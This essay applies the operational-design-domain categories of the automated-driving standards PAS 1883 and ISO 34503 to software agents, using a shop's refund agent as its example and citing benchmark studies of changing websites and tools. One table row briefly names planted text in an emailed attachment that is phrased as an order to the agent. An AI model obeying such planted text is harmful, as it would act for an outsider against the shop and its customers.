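# Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements: applying the top-level split of vehicle operating domains to software agents

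## Operational design domains, the two standards and software agents

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that the makers of an automated system designed it to handle. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road types, weather and traffic. Engineers call each condition an attribute and state which values it may take, such as rainfall up to a certain rate, or motorways but not minor roads. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sets out how to write an ODD in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), as does the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Road Vehicles* (2023). Both documents sort attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Roughly, scenery is what stays in place, environmental conditions are the weather and radio links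 around the vehicle, and dynamic elements are whatever moves.

A software agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by using other programs. It encounters websites, files, slow networks, customers and other agents much as a vehicle encounters roads, fog and cyclists. BSI and ISO wrote their headings only for road vehicles, so applying them to software needs an argument. The headings might work well for agents, or the resemblance might be little more than a metaphor.

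### What a vehicle maker writes down

The maker of a low-speed shuttle for a public park might allow it to operate in shared space (ground shared with pedestrians and cyclists), in light rain and among pedestrians, and exclude motorways, heavier rain and everything else. The scale that BSI suggests defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm an hour.

An annex to the same document reproduces a real ODD of this kind, from the Capri project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. It excludes every type of public road and allows only shared space. It permits wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm an hour (heavy on BSI's scale), and operation by day or night. The surface may have cracks but not potholes. Pedestrians, other vulnerable road users and animals may be present.

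Attributes can also depend on one another. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. If each attribute *i* has a set of permitted values *P<sub>i</sub>*, the simplest ODD is the product *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> × … × *P<sub>n</sub>*, which contains every combination of permitted values. A dependency like the one between rain and speed removes some of those combinations. This is why BSI warns that a checklist, though easy to fill in, can omit conditions that a written definition would include.

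A maker writes all this down to tell buyers and regulators what the vehicle can and cannot do, and to support a safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to use. Customers can also write ODDs, as a city council might when it specifies a shuttle service it wants to buy. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a manufacturer may set limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue, as well as for engineering ones.

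### Why the limits matter at levels 3 and 4

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task for a sustained period. That task covers every real-time function of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, changing speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic choices such as where to go and when to set off.

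SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, a person supervises and does part of the driving. At level 3, the system performs the entire driving task, while a person is ready to take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition", by itself. Level 5 has no ODD limits.

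Systems at levels 1 and 2 also have limited ODDs, but a supervising driver can watch for conditions such as approaching fog. At levels 3 and 4 nobody has to be watching, so the system itself must detect that it is reaching its limits. Under SAE International's definitions, every feature at these two levels monitors and enforces its own ODD and does not engage outside it. A feature can also leave its ODD without meeting a hazard, as a level 3 feature for traffic jams does when the traffic clears. If the person in the driver's seat then ignores the request to take over, the vehicle may stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lamps.

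A buyer therefore learns rather little from the level number alone. Airport shuttles on fixed, fenced courses have operated at level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can reach them. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build, despite its lower number. Regulators now have to deal with these operating limits as well. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The guidance for them includes detailed advice on defining an ODD, according to a summary by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

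### Designed for, sent to, and meeting now

An ODD describes a system rather than an actual place, for which ISO has separate terms. The target operational domain is the conditions in which people expect to use the system. The current operational domain is the conditions immediately around the system at this moment. For the park shuttle, the ODD includes light rain and pedestrians. The target domain is the park all year, including during cloudbursts and school holidays, and the current domain might be a dry path with two joggers on it.

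ISO is not entirely clear about how the ODD and the target domain should relate. It first says that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD. A few lines later it expects the ODD of any system working in a target domain to contain that whole domain, and then it allows for either case. The most sensible reading is that the larger ODD is the requirement and the larger target domain is what often happens in practice. It is also possible that neither contains the other. For example, a shuttle might cope with snow, which never falls in the park where it runs, but fail in the cloudbursts that the park gets every summer.

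On any reading, if the target domain goes beyond the ODD, the developer has to add measures to reduce the risk. ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event in the target domain, so a system needs a way to fall back safely when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for.

### From PAS 1883 to ISO 34503

The 2020 BSI document is PAS 1883:2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full British Standard and is not one. The UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles sponsored PAS 1883, and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was its technical author. It took effect on 31 August 2020, and BSI (2020) announced it as the first taxonomy for specifying the ODD of an automated driving system.

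ISO published the international version, ISO 34503:2023, in August 2023, after its member bodies voted on a draft between July and September 2022. According to BSI (2025), the 2020 document informed the ISO text. Because the two overlapped, BSI rewrote its own as a guide to applying the international one. It released the guide, PAS 1883:2025, on 13 March 2025 and withdrew the 2020 text on 25 March.

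BSI's new guide, *Operational design domain* (2025), explains the grammar of ODD statements in more detail and gives more examples. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users, and drops the material that the ISO standard replaced. The 2023 standard is therefore now the main text, with the 2025 guide as its companion. The withdrawn 2020 document is still worth reading for its full definitions and worked examples. However, the wording of the headings changed between 2020 and 2023, so anyone who quotes a definition should give its year.

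### How a software agent works

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a system that observes its environment, tracks the state of its task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. Because the definition requires this loop, it excludes a language model answering a single question and a fixed script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

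A language model cannot do this alone. Guo and colleagues write the agent as a pair, ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is one or more models and *H* is the harness, the software around them. The harness determines what input the model receives and which actions it can take, carries out those actions, stores information between steps, and checks for errors.

For example, suppose a customer tells an online shop's refund agent that a £60 kettle never arrived. The harness gives the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model picks a next step, in this case looking up the order record, and writes it as a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result as text, which becomes the next observation. On the next turn, the model might check the courier's tracking website and find the parcel marked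 as delivered. It might then request proof of delivery from the courier's AI agent before paying or refusing the refund.

This agent's closest equivalent to the dynamic driving task is the work it does from the customer's first message until her case is closed. As with a vehicle, someone else made the strategic choice. Here, the shop decided that the agent would handle refunds.

Fourteen things bear on how that task goes.

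| Item | Its part in a refund |
|---|---|
| Order database | Holds what each customer bought, the price and the order's status |
| Courier's tracking website | Shows where a parcel is, on pages that the courier can redesign |
| Refund policy document | Sets out who qualifies for a refund and until when |
| Payments interface | Sends money back when the agent calls it |
| Interface latency | The delay between a call and its answer |
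| Request rate limit | Caps how many calls the agent may make in a minute |
| Sale-day load | The surge of orders and complaints around a big sale |
| Customer | Asks for the refund, answers questions, may change the request |
| Approving supervisor | A member of staff who decides on larger refunds |
| Courier's own AI agent | Answers questions about parcels on the courier's behalf |
| Outsider's text inside an emailed attachment | Words that a third party planted in a file, phrased as an order to the agent |
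| Nightly accounting job | A scheduled program that closes the day's books and updates order records |
| The agent's memory | Notes that the agent keeps from earlier steps and earlier cases |
| The agent's £200 refund limit | The most it may pay without the supervisor's approval |

The ODD vocabulary fits this case fairly easily. If the shop's engineers designed and tested the agent for a payments interface that responds within five seconds, that limit belongs in the ODD. The target domain is the shop's whole year, including sale days when a response takes twenty seconds, and the current domain is the set of conditions the agent meets during this one refund. When a response takes longer than five seconds, the agent needs a fallback, perhaps to stop before paying and pass the case to the supervisor.

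Finding a safe stop for an agent takes more care than finding one for a vehicle, though. A parked vehicle usually stays parked, but an agent that stops halfway through a refund may leave the order marked as refunded when no money has gone out, and the nightly accounting job will then process the mistake as though it were correct.

### What the top-level categories are for

A flat list of fourteen items is manageable, but a full ODD is much longer. Top-level categories are useful mainly because they help people deal with that length.

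One use of the headings is to find omissions. An engineer who lists the refund agent's surroundings from memory will think of the order database and the customer, and may well forget the accounting job, which never contacts the agent but changes records it relies on. Going through the headings prompts the engineer to look for what they forgot. Without that search, an ODD can be as lopsided as the first sample checklist in BSI's annex, which covers road types, lanes, gradients, surfaces and signs in some detail but has no entry for weather or other traffic. BSI meant the checklist only to illustrate a format, but a real ODD with the same gaps would look just as thorough at first glance.

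Categories also provide a place for new attributes. BSI requires an ODD to remain open to additions and advises against any that conflict with existing attributes. If the refund agent's shop starts taking complaints by telephone, somebody has to decide which category voice calls belong in, and two engineers working separately should choose the same one.

Developers also use the ODD in testing. Under ISO's approach, they begin by analysing it to produce test scenarios, which combine particular conditions with particular behaviour by the vehicle and the traffic around it. They include scenarios inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary, then compare the set with the ODD to find what they have not covered. They can also use attributes to search a large library of scenarios. A category is of little use to a tester unless the things in it call for similar tests.

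The choice of categories also matters because BSI lets developers use a general term in an ODD but then holds them to everything the term covers. A manufacturer that simply allows roundabouts must ensure its vehicle can handle mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts, with and without signals. An agent developer who wrote "websites: allowed" would be making the same kind of commitment, but websites vary far more than roundabouts.

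## How the standards separate scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements

Anyone who adds a condition to an ODD has to put it under one of the three headings. In the draft of the international standard, ISO (2022) told developers to place each addition in "the correct hierarchy and group" and to justify the choice. The definitions of the headings are only a line or two long and provide little basis for a justification, and the definition of environmental conditions changed twice in three years.

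### The definitions in 2020, 2022 and 2023

The table sets BSI's wording beside the draft and the text that ISO (2023) finally published. DDT stands for the dynamic driving task.

| Heading | BSI, 2020 | ISO, 2022 draft | ISO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery ("scenery elements" from 2022) | "non-movable elements of the ADS-equipped vehicle's operating environment" | The same, with a note limiting the definition to the context of an ODD | The same in the singular, with a further note that non-movable elements need not be static |
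| Environmental conditions | "weather and other atmospheric conditions" | The same, "as well as information technology connectivity" | "weather or another atmospheric condition", plus "other conditions of the environment which are not defined as scenery elements", plus connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | "all movable objects and actors in the ODD within the DDT timeframe" | The same | "movable object or actor in the ODD within the DDT timeframe" |

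Scenery and dynamic elements hardly changed, while environmental conditions grew each time. BSI already listed connectivity under environmental conditions in 2020, even though a mobile phone signal is not an atmospheric condition, so the 2022 addition only brought the definition into line with the list. The 2023 addition goes further by counting any condition of the environment that isn't scenery as an environmental condition, which makes the heading partly a leftover category.

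If a company lets its shuttle run only until ten at night, when its support staff go home, the 2020 definitions have no heading for that closing time. It isn't a fixed part of the surroundings, it can't move, and it isn't weather. BSI's list includes day and night, but as levels of light. Under the 2023 wording, the closing time is an environmental condition.

However, the new wording excludes only scenery from environmental conditions, not dynamic elements. Read literally, it makes traffic density an environmental condition, because density is a condition of the environment and isn't scenery. BSI instead lists density, volume and flow rate under dynamic elements. ISO presumably meant to exclude both scenery and dynamic elements. FAME's *Environmental condition* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, repeats ISO's sentence unchanged as the "current consensus".

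ISO describes scenery as "non-movable", but scenery can still change state. The 2023 note gives traffic lights and movable bridges as examples. Only in the 2022 draft does ISO explain the reasoning more fully. Some bridges open to let ships through, and traffic on some roads changes direction with the time of day, yet the bridges and roads stay where they are. The draft therefore counts everything with a fixed location as scenery, even if its state changes. The published note is consistent with this rule but doesn't state it.

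The draft also describes scenery as spatially fixed "relative to the ego vehicle", another name for the subject vehicle. This can't be right as written, and "fixed" has to mean fixed relative to the ground. Otherwise, when the car is moving, a lorry ahead at the same speed would count as fixed and a lamp post would not.

### Where the split came from

BSI cites Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues' *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (2015) for its definition of dynamic elements. The researchers worked at the Technical University of Braunschweig and wanted to settle what a vehicle's perception software should pass to its planning software. Engineers were using "scene", "situation" and "scenario" for this in contradictory ways.

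They define a scene as a snapshot containing the scenery, the dynamic elements, each actor's and observer's representation of its own state and skills, and the relationships among all of these. A situation is what one actor has to take into account when choosing what to do next, given its goals. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with actions and events in between.

Their example is a car approaching a junction beside a cyclist on a separate cycle lane. The cyclist is always part of the scene, but may be irrelevant, and so not part of the car's situation, if the car is going straight on and the cyclist can't leave the lane. If the car has to turn right across the lane, the cyclist is part of its situation too.

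Geyer and colleagues had already used the terms "scenery" and "dynamic elements" in 2014, in a set of definitions modelled on the theatre. Ulbrich and colleagues understood Geyer's scenes to last several seconds, for instance while one car overtakes another. They objected that it is hard to determine when such a scene ends, so they defined a scene as a single instant.

That decision also led Ulbrich and colleagues to count rain and daylight as scenery, because they barely change in a few milliseconds. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) still quoted their definition, including weather, the year after BSI published its three headings. The split between scenery and dynamic elements comes from the research literature, but the separate heading for environmental conditions departs from the paper that BSI cites.

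BSI doesn't explain the departure. The most likely reason is that an ODD has to hold for a whole trip, and rain can start halfway through one. BSI also says that environmental conditions can affect every function of the vehicle, from perception to actuator control, and that they are among the biggest obstacles to early deployment.

The meaning of "dynamic" also shifted slightly. For Ulbrich and colleagues, an element is dynamic if it is moving or has both the ability and enough energy to move. BSI and ISO use "movable" and add a time limit, the time frame of the driving task. BSI doesn't define that time frame. ISO describes an ODD as the conditions for driving safely "during a trip", so a single trip seems the sensible reading. Without some limit, even lamp posts could count as dynamic, because a council might move them over twenty years.

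Later work has mostly kept the three headings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) still lists them as ISO's top-level split. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the standards association ASAM, uses similar headings: scenery, environment and dynamic objects.

In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned ISO's taxonomy into code with one template file per heading. They argued that smaller modules help scattered teams avoid errors. Attributes in different files still depend on one another. In their example, an ODD that includes trucks needs lanes wider than 2.6 metres, so an entry under dynamic elements restricts one under scenery.

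### A sorting procedure

The definitions imply a procedure for sorting a new item, although BSI and ISO don't set it out as one:

1. Is the item an object or actor that could leave its place during the trip? If so, it is a dynamic element.
2. If not, does it have a fixed place? If so, it is scenery, whatever state it is in.
3. Anything left over is an environmental condition.

The order of the questions matters for things that are standing still but could set off. A parked car has a place, so a developer who asked about places first would call it scenery. The phrase "object or actor" matters because weather also moves. A rain front can cross a city in an hour, but it is hardly an object in the way a lorry is. "Leave its place" is narrower than "move" because the deck of a lifting bridge moves while the bridge stays in place.

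*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives notation that sharpens the distinction. An attribute *A* has a value *I<sub>A</sub>*(*t*, *x*, *y*) at each time *t* and location (*x*, *y*). Rainfall fits this notation because it has a value everywhere, even if the value is often zero.

For a lamp post or a cyclist, it is easier to begin with the thing's own position, *p*(*t*). Over a trip that lasts from time 0 to time *T*, the lamp post keeps *p*(*t*) = *p*(0), while the cyclist's position could change. Scenery and dynamic elements are then things that have positions, and environmental conditions are mostly quantities that have values at positions. (The shuttle's closing time is an exception, as it is neither.)

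Shakeri doesn't use the notation to sort attributes under headings, and argues that ISO's taxonomy has the wrong name because it describes the surroundings in which vehicles in general operate, while an ODD is the part of those surroundings that one particular system can handle. The criticism seems fair, but renaming the taxonomy wouldn't change its headings, so the attributes would be sorted the same way.

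### Hard cases from the standards

Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery, as they do in ISO's classification. The classification of traffic lights was once disputed. Ulbrich and colleagues read Geyer's definitions as placing a light's position in the scenery but its state among the dynamic elements. This split has some appeal, since drivers react to the colour. Ulbrich and colleagues kept both in the scenery because they required only that the light stay in one place, and they treated variable speed limit signs the same way.

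A vehicle still has to monitor a traffic light that is classified as scenery. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) reports that extending another scheme, the six-layer model, from motorways to cities required adding a concept for traffic light states.

Parked cars are dynamic elements under the procedure, and BSI explicitly counts parked and stationary vehicles as traffic. This is more practical than asking whether a thing has enough energy to move, because a passing vehicle can't detect whether a parked car's tank is empty. Classification can still be difficult. Ulbrich and colleagues warned in 2015 that perception systems might not distinguish a statue from a pedestrian standing still, and so might misclassify either one.

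Weather causes ice and floodwater on roads, but BSI lists both under scenery, as conditions of the road surface, along with standing water and lying snow. The procedure gives the same result, because a patch of ice stays in place for the length of most trips. Falling snow has no fixed place, so it comes under environmental conditions, and a single snowstorm affects entries under both headings. The Capri project's ODD for its trial in the London park permitted light and moderate snowfall and small depths of lying snow, but no ice.

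Separate entries for road surface and weather make sense because a road can be icy under a clear sky. But not every scheme based on the same standard keeps them separate. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), a deliberately simple scheme derived from ISO's, gives ice as an example of an environmental condition that affects how a vehicle handles.

BSI's list of road surface conditions also includes mirages, because reflections from the surface can affect a vehicle's sensors. Unlike the standard, the procedure classifies a mirage as an environmental condition, because it isn't an object and has no fixed place.

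BSI puts street lamps and their light in different categories. The lamp is a fixed road structure, and therefore scenery, while its light is artificial illumination, an environmental condition. Oncoming headlights are also artificial illumination, although the car carrying them is a dynamic element. The separate entries are consistent, but a developer who rules out a lamp may forget to rule out its light, or the reverse. The procedure also works less well for the light than for the lamp, because the light falls on the same patch of road every night and so seems to have a fixed place.

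The overlap is worse with positioning signals. BSI lists "interference zones" under scenery, with tall buildings that block the signal as an example. It also lists positioning under environmental conditions, with signal strength and interference as possible details. If a vehicle loses its GPS signal between two towers, both entries apply. The best argument for having both is that they have different uses. A surveyor can mark the zone on a map in advance, but only the vehicle can measure the signal when it arrives there.

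Refuse collection is probably the strangest entry, because BSI classes it as scenery, listing it as a temporary road structure alongside road works and detours. The lorry and its crew are traffic, but BSI may have been thinking of the lane they block for a few minutes.

The procedure sorts objects well, but most of these difficulties involve the effects objects have on their surroundings, such as lighting a road or blocking a signal, which an ODD also has to list. An effect can reasonably be grouped with its cause, with the place where it occurs, or with other conditions of the same kind, and BSI doesn't choose consistently among these.

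### Why the split works on roads

The procedure relies on some physical facts that the definitions take for granted and that software need not share.

An object on a road is in only one place at a time, so a developer can find out whether that place is fixed and record the answer on a map before the vehicle sets off. The map also gives the vehicle time to react. ISO's 2022 draft requires a system to monitor its ODD so that it can forecast a boundary early enough to respond. At 70 mph a vehicle covers about 31 metres a second, so if its map shows that the permitted road ends in 500 metres, it has about 16 seconds to slow down or hand over.

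Bodies also move continuously. A lorry can't disappear from one lane and reappear in another, so a vehicle that has seen it once can work out roughly where it could be a moment later. Two cars approaching each other at 30 metres a second each are 6 metres closer after a tenth of a second, and no sudden manoeuvre can change that distance much. This makes "movable" a manageable category for engineers, because even an object that moves unexpectedly has to start from its current position.

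A single vehicle also hardly changes the road or the weather. Traffic does wear ruts into a road, and BSI lists ruts as a surface feature, but one vehicle doesn't make them in one trip. A developer can therefore describe the road and the weather without first asking what the vehicle will do. But other road users brake, swerve or wave the vehicle through depending on how it behaves, which alone is a good reason to give them their own heading.

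### Four tests for a set of categories

None of this shows whether the headings are good ones. The four tests below were devised to compare how well the headings work on roads and in software, and don't come from BSI, ISO or the research on ODDs.

| Test | Question | Result for road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Does each item fit under only one heading? | Mostly |
| Complete | Does every item fit under some heading? | Yes, since 2023 |
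| Stable | Does an item stay under the same heading throughout a task? | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Informative | Does the heading tell an engineer how to check or test the item? | Mostly |

The main problem with overlapping categories is that two entries can conflict. An ODD might permit streets where tall buildings block positioning signals and, under another heading, require a strong signal at all times. Each entry looks reasonable by itself, and two engineers filling in separate headings might never notice the conflict.

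A catch-all heading makes a list complete with little effort, because anything can go under it, but readers learn little about an item from finding it there. Extending the list, as BSI allowed in 2020, takes more work, but it makes the developer think about what kind of thing the new item is.

The headings do best on stability, because they depend on what an item could do over the trip, not on what it is doing now. A pedestrian who pauses at the kerb remains a dynamic element. Items do occasionally move from one heading to another, as when falling snow settles on the ground, or when a rock drops from a lorry and goes from being part of the traffic to what BSI calls surface contamination.

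The split is informative because each heading calls for noticeably different work. Scenery consists largely of types that a developer permits or excludes, such as roundabouts or cobbles. A tester can try them by finding a suitable road.

BSI asks for weather measurements and specifies how to take them. Wind speed should be an average, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, with a separate figure for gusts based on 3-second averages. A rainfall figure must state the area and time it covers, because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A tester can raise quantities like these step by step until the vehicle fails.

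Dynamic elements need a script, because a test scenario has to lay down how the traffic behaves.

Ice is again the awkward case because it is scenery that no map shows in advance. A vehicle has to look for it while driving, as it does for fog.

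## Websites, files and databases as scenery

Scenery on a road has a fixed place, while software has addresses. A web page has a URL, a file has a path, and a programming interface has a name that an agent uses to call it. BSI and ISO don't discuss addresses of this kind, but if an address can stand in for a location, anything an agent reads or changes at an address (a resource) could count as scenery.

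### Addresses as locations

The best argument for the mapping is that an address identifies a thing whatever state it is in. The record of the kettle order may go from "dispatched" to "delivered" to "refunded", but the agent still finds it under the same order number. ISO classes movable bridges as scenery for a similar reason.

Addresses also do much of the work of a map. The shop's engineers can list the resources that the refund agent will need and try each one before the agent handles a single case. Enforcing a boundary is even easier than on a road. A vehicle has to estimate its position, whereas the harness can compare the address in a tool call with a list of permitted addresses before it carries out the call. (Redirects complicate this, because a page at a permitted address can forward the agent to another one.)

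Fixed features of a resource can cause failures, much as potholes do. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested language models as support staff for a simulated seller of computer parts. The product database stored one brand as "VortexLabs", but three models searched for "Vortex Labs", with a space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the brand's graphics cards. An engineer could have recorded the database's spelling in advance.

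Files are easy to move, but they fit better under scenery than under dynamic elements. A file's path rarely changes in the middle of a task, and a file never moves by itself. A file that someone deletes or renames while the agent is working is still scenery, like a lamp post that a lorry knocks down.

Researchers already describe a software agent's surroundings as a kind of place. The survey *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong et al., 2025) defines an agent's environment as the system or platform in which it operates, such as a desktop, a phone or the web. This definition is too coarse for an ODD, which needs counterparts for the finer entries that BSI lists under scenery, and some of those entries carry over to software better than others.

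| Entry under scenery | Counterpart for an agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Network domains, customer accounts | Good: a developer can state the boundary in advance |
| Drivable area | Resources the agent can reach | Fair: being able to reach a resource isn't permission to use it |
| Signs | Tool names and descriptions, labels on buttons | Good |
| Gates and toll plazas | Login pages, checks that block automated visitors | Good |
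| Temporary structures | Maintenance pages, pop-up windows | Good |
| Junctions | Menus and links | Poor: they offer a choice of routes, but no traffic crosses |
| Lane widths, gradients, bends | None | Addresses have no size or shape |

Because websites, files and databases have no geometry, an agent gets no warning that it is near a boundary. A vehicle approaches the end of its permitted road over several seconds, but an agent can go from a permitted address to a forbidden one in a single step, so the harness has to check every call.

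### Resources that the agent rewrites

A vehicle leaves the road more or less as it found it, while people often deploy agents precisely to change things. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, offer a simple way to describe this. They treat every tool call as an operation on a database *D* that represents the agent's whole environment. Each tool *f* has a type, op(*f*), which is either "read" or "write". Calling *f* with inputs *α* means applying that operation to *D*:

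API(*f*, *α*) ≡ op(*f*)(*α*; *D*)

A read returns information and leaves *D* as it was. A write turns *D* into a new state, *D*′.

Fang and colleagues used this idea to build simulated environments for training agents. They collected more than 30,000 programming interfaces, sorted them into over 1,000 domains, and gave each domain its own database structure. They then turned the interfaces into short programs that read or change their domain's database.

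A refund for the kettle looks like this in their terms, if the agent decides to pay:

| Step | Type | Order record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Read | £60 paid, nothing refunded |
| Open the courier's tracking page | Read | No change |
| Check the refund policy | Read | No change |
| Send £60 through the payments interface | Write | No change, although the money has gone |
| Mark the order as refunded | Write | £60 refunded |

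If the agent repeats the lookup at the end, its own actions will have changed the answer. If it stops after the fourth step, the record still shows no refund, and a second agent that picks up the case may pay the customer again. A proper description of this order database therefore has to include what the refund agent does to it.

Misreadings also become more serious, because an agent that acts on one can leave a wrong record behind, whereas a vehicle that misreads a road sign doesn't change the sign for the next driver. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' tasks, a customer asking about graphics cards said that the name under her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself, but GPT-5 took the remark as an instruction to change the account name.

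The single database is a simplification. A real refund involves systems belonging to the shop, its bank and the courier, and no one party can restore them all to an earlier state. An email to the customer also counts as a write, but it can't be unsent.

### Websites that change at the same address

Unlike roads, which usually change slowly and with notice, websites can change overnight, and their owners have no duty to tell the people who run agents on them.

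The best evidence of how quickly this happens comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Mind2Web (2023) pairs tasks on real websites with recordings of how to complete them. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promised to replace tasks as they expire.

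The 47% figure includes tasks that an agent could still complete by a different route from the recorded one, so fewer than 47% had become impossible. A year earlier, *WebCanvas* (2024), which left out tasks tied to particular dates, reported that 96 of the 780 Mind2Web tasks it selected, or about 12%, had expired. The criteria differ too much for the two numbers to show a trend.

Other benchmarks age in the same way. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live sites, because they were out of date and changing their dates wouldn't fix them. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 public tasks either no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years rather than 100. An agent that reads such a page correctly can still be marked wrong.

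None of this shows how much the changes hurt agents. To measure that, researchers have to change the site and keep the task the same. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) does this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can process images, worked from marked-up screenshots, it succeeded on 2.6% of tasks with the worst version and 21.4% with the best. When it read the page's code instead, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. The human baseline was 97.1% on all six versions.

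Training on a single version could lower a model's score on another. The text model Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the version that represents today's designs without extra training, but 9.7% after training on the oldest version alone. Training on five versions raised its score on the held-out sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. These are small models with low scores, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact numbers.

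El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, found something similar with real software updates. They moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. Agents that started afresh did better on the newer versions, but agents that relied on notes saved from version 15 often did worse than agents with no notes.

| Method, on GitLab 18.9 | Successes out of 180, starting afresh | Successes out of 180, with notes from version 15 |
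|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

The first two methods had often saved details such as identifiers for particular buttons, which no longer matched the page. SKILL.nb checks conditions before and after each step, and falls back on a plain-language description when its saved code doesn't fit. The problem was therefore the agents' outdated information rather than the new layout itself. Outdated road maps cause the same problem for vehicles, which supports treating websites as scenery. An ODD entry for a website should state which version the engineers tested, or at least the date of the test.

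Stale knowledge may not explain every drop, though. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) let agents learn reusable skills on three web systems, then switched the version or visual theme while keeping 355 tasks otherwise equivalent. One method, ASI, fell from 53.65% to 41.84%. But its agents called a learned skill only about ten times per hundred tasks on the changed sites, so even if every call had failed, that wouldn't account for the whole fall of almost twelve points. Some of the new pages were probably harder for these agents to use.

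Chen and colleagues also added pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. On the original sites, these cut ASI's success rate to 24.43%, a much larger drop than the redesign caused. If pop-ups correspond to roadworks, developers should give temporary structures at least as much attention as permanent ones.

Many smaller changes are nearly harmless. When *SCAFFOLD* (2026) shuffled hidden labels in a page's code at every load, its own method lost 2.1 percentage points and two rival methods lost between 3.6 and 4.4. The meaning of a control seems to matter more than the arrangement of the page's code. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of runs on undisturbed pages contained the same action twice in a row. This share rose to 61.7% when the pages' structure changed and to about 96% under the disturbances to meaning.

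### Tools that change under the same name

An agent usually chooses a tool by reading a description of it, which adds a layer that web pages lack. The description works like a road sign, and someone can rewrite it without changing the tool.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that programs called servers use to offer tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers. They found that 32.5% of the tools in the first versions had been modified by the latest versions, and 22.1% had been removed.

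A language model then altered the tools on 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Another model graded agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. All three models have since been superseded. Scores fell by an average of 0.81 points when tool descriptions were updated, nearly as much as the 0.96 when new tools were added, but by only 0.13 when tools were removed.

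In one case, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either city names or station codes, and at first the agent gave the city names and got every train. The altered description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. Although the city names would still have worked, the agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations, and missed the other trains.

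It is less clear that change itself caused the lower scores. The agents had no experience of the original tools, so they had nothing to unlearn. But Liu and colleagues had written the tasks for the original tools and kept only those that were clearly solvable with them. When they tried real older versions of some servers, scores also fell, from 7.56 to 6.63 for GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that tasks suit the version they were written for. That should still worry a shop that built and tested an agent around one version of its tools.

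Small differences in wording can also determine which resource an agent uses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models two email tools that were identical except for the name of one input. When the input was named "to" in one tool and "recipient_id" in the other, the models chose the second tool 1–10% of the time. When "receiver" replaced "recipient_id", they chose it 35–51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a request for an account number rather than an email address.

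The survey of 367,174 tools also shows that a tool's name alone does not reliably identify it. The survey includes 169 tools called "send_email", with 78 different sets of inputs between them. An ODD entry for a tool needs at least the server's name, the tool's name and a copy of the description and inputs that the engineers tested.

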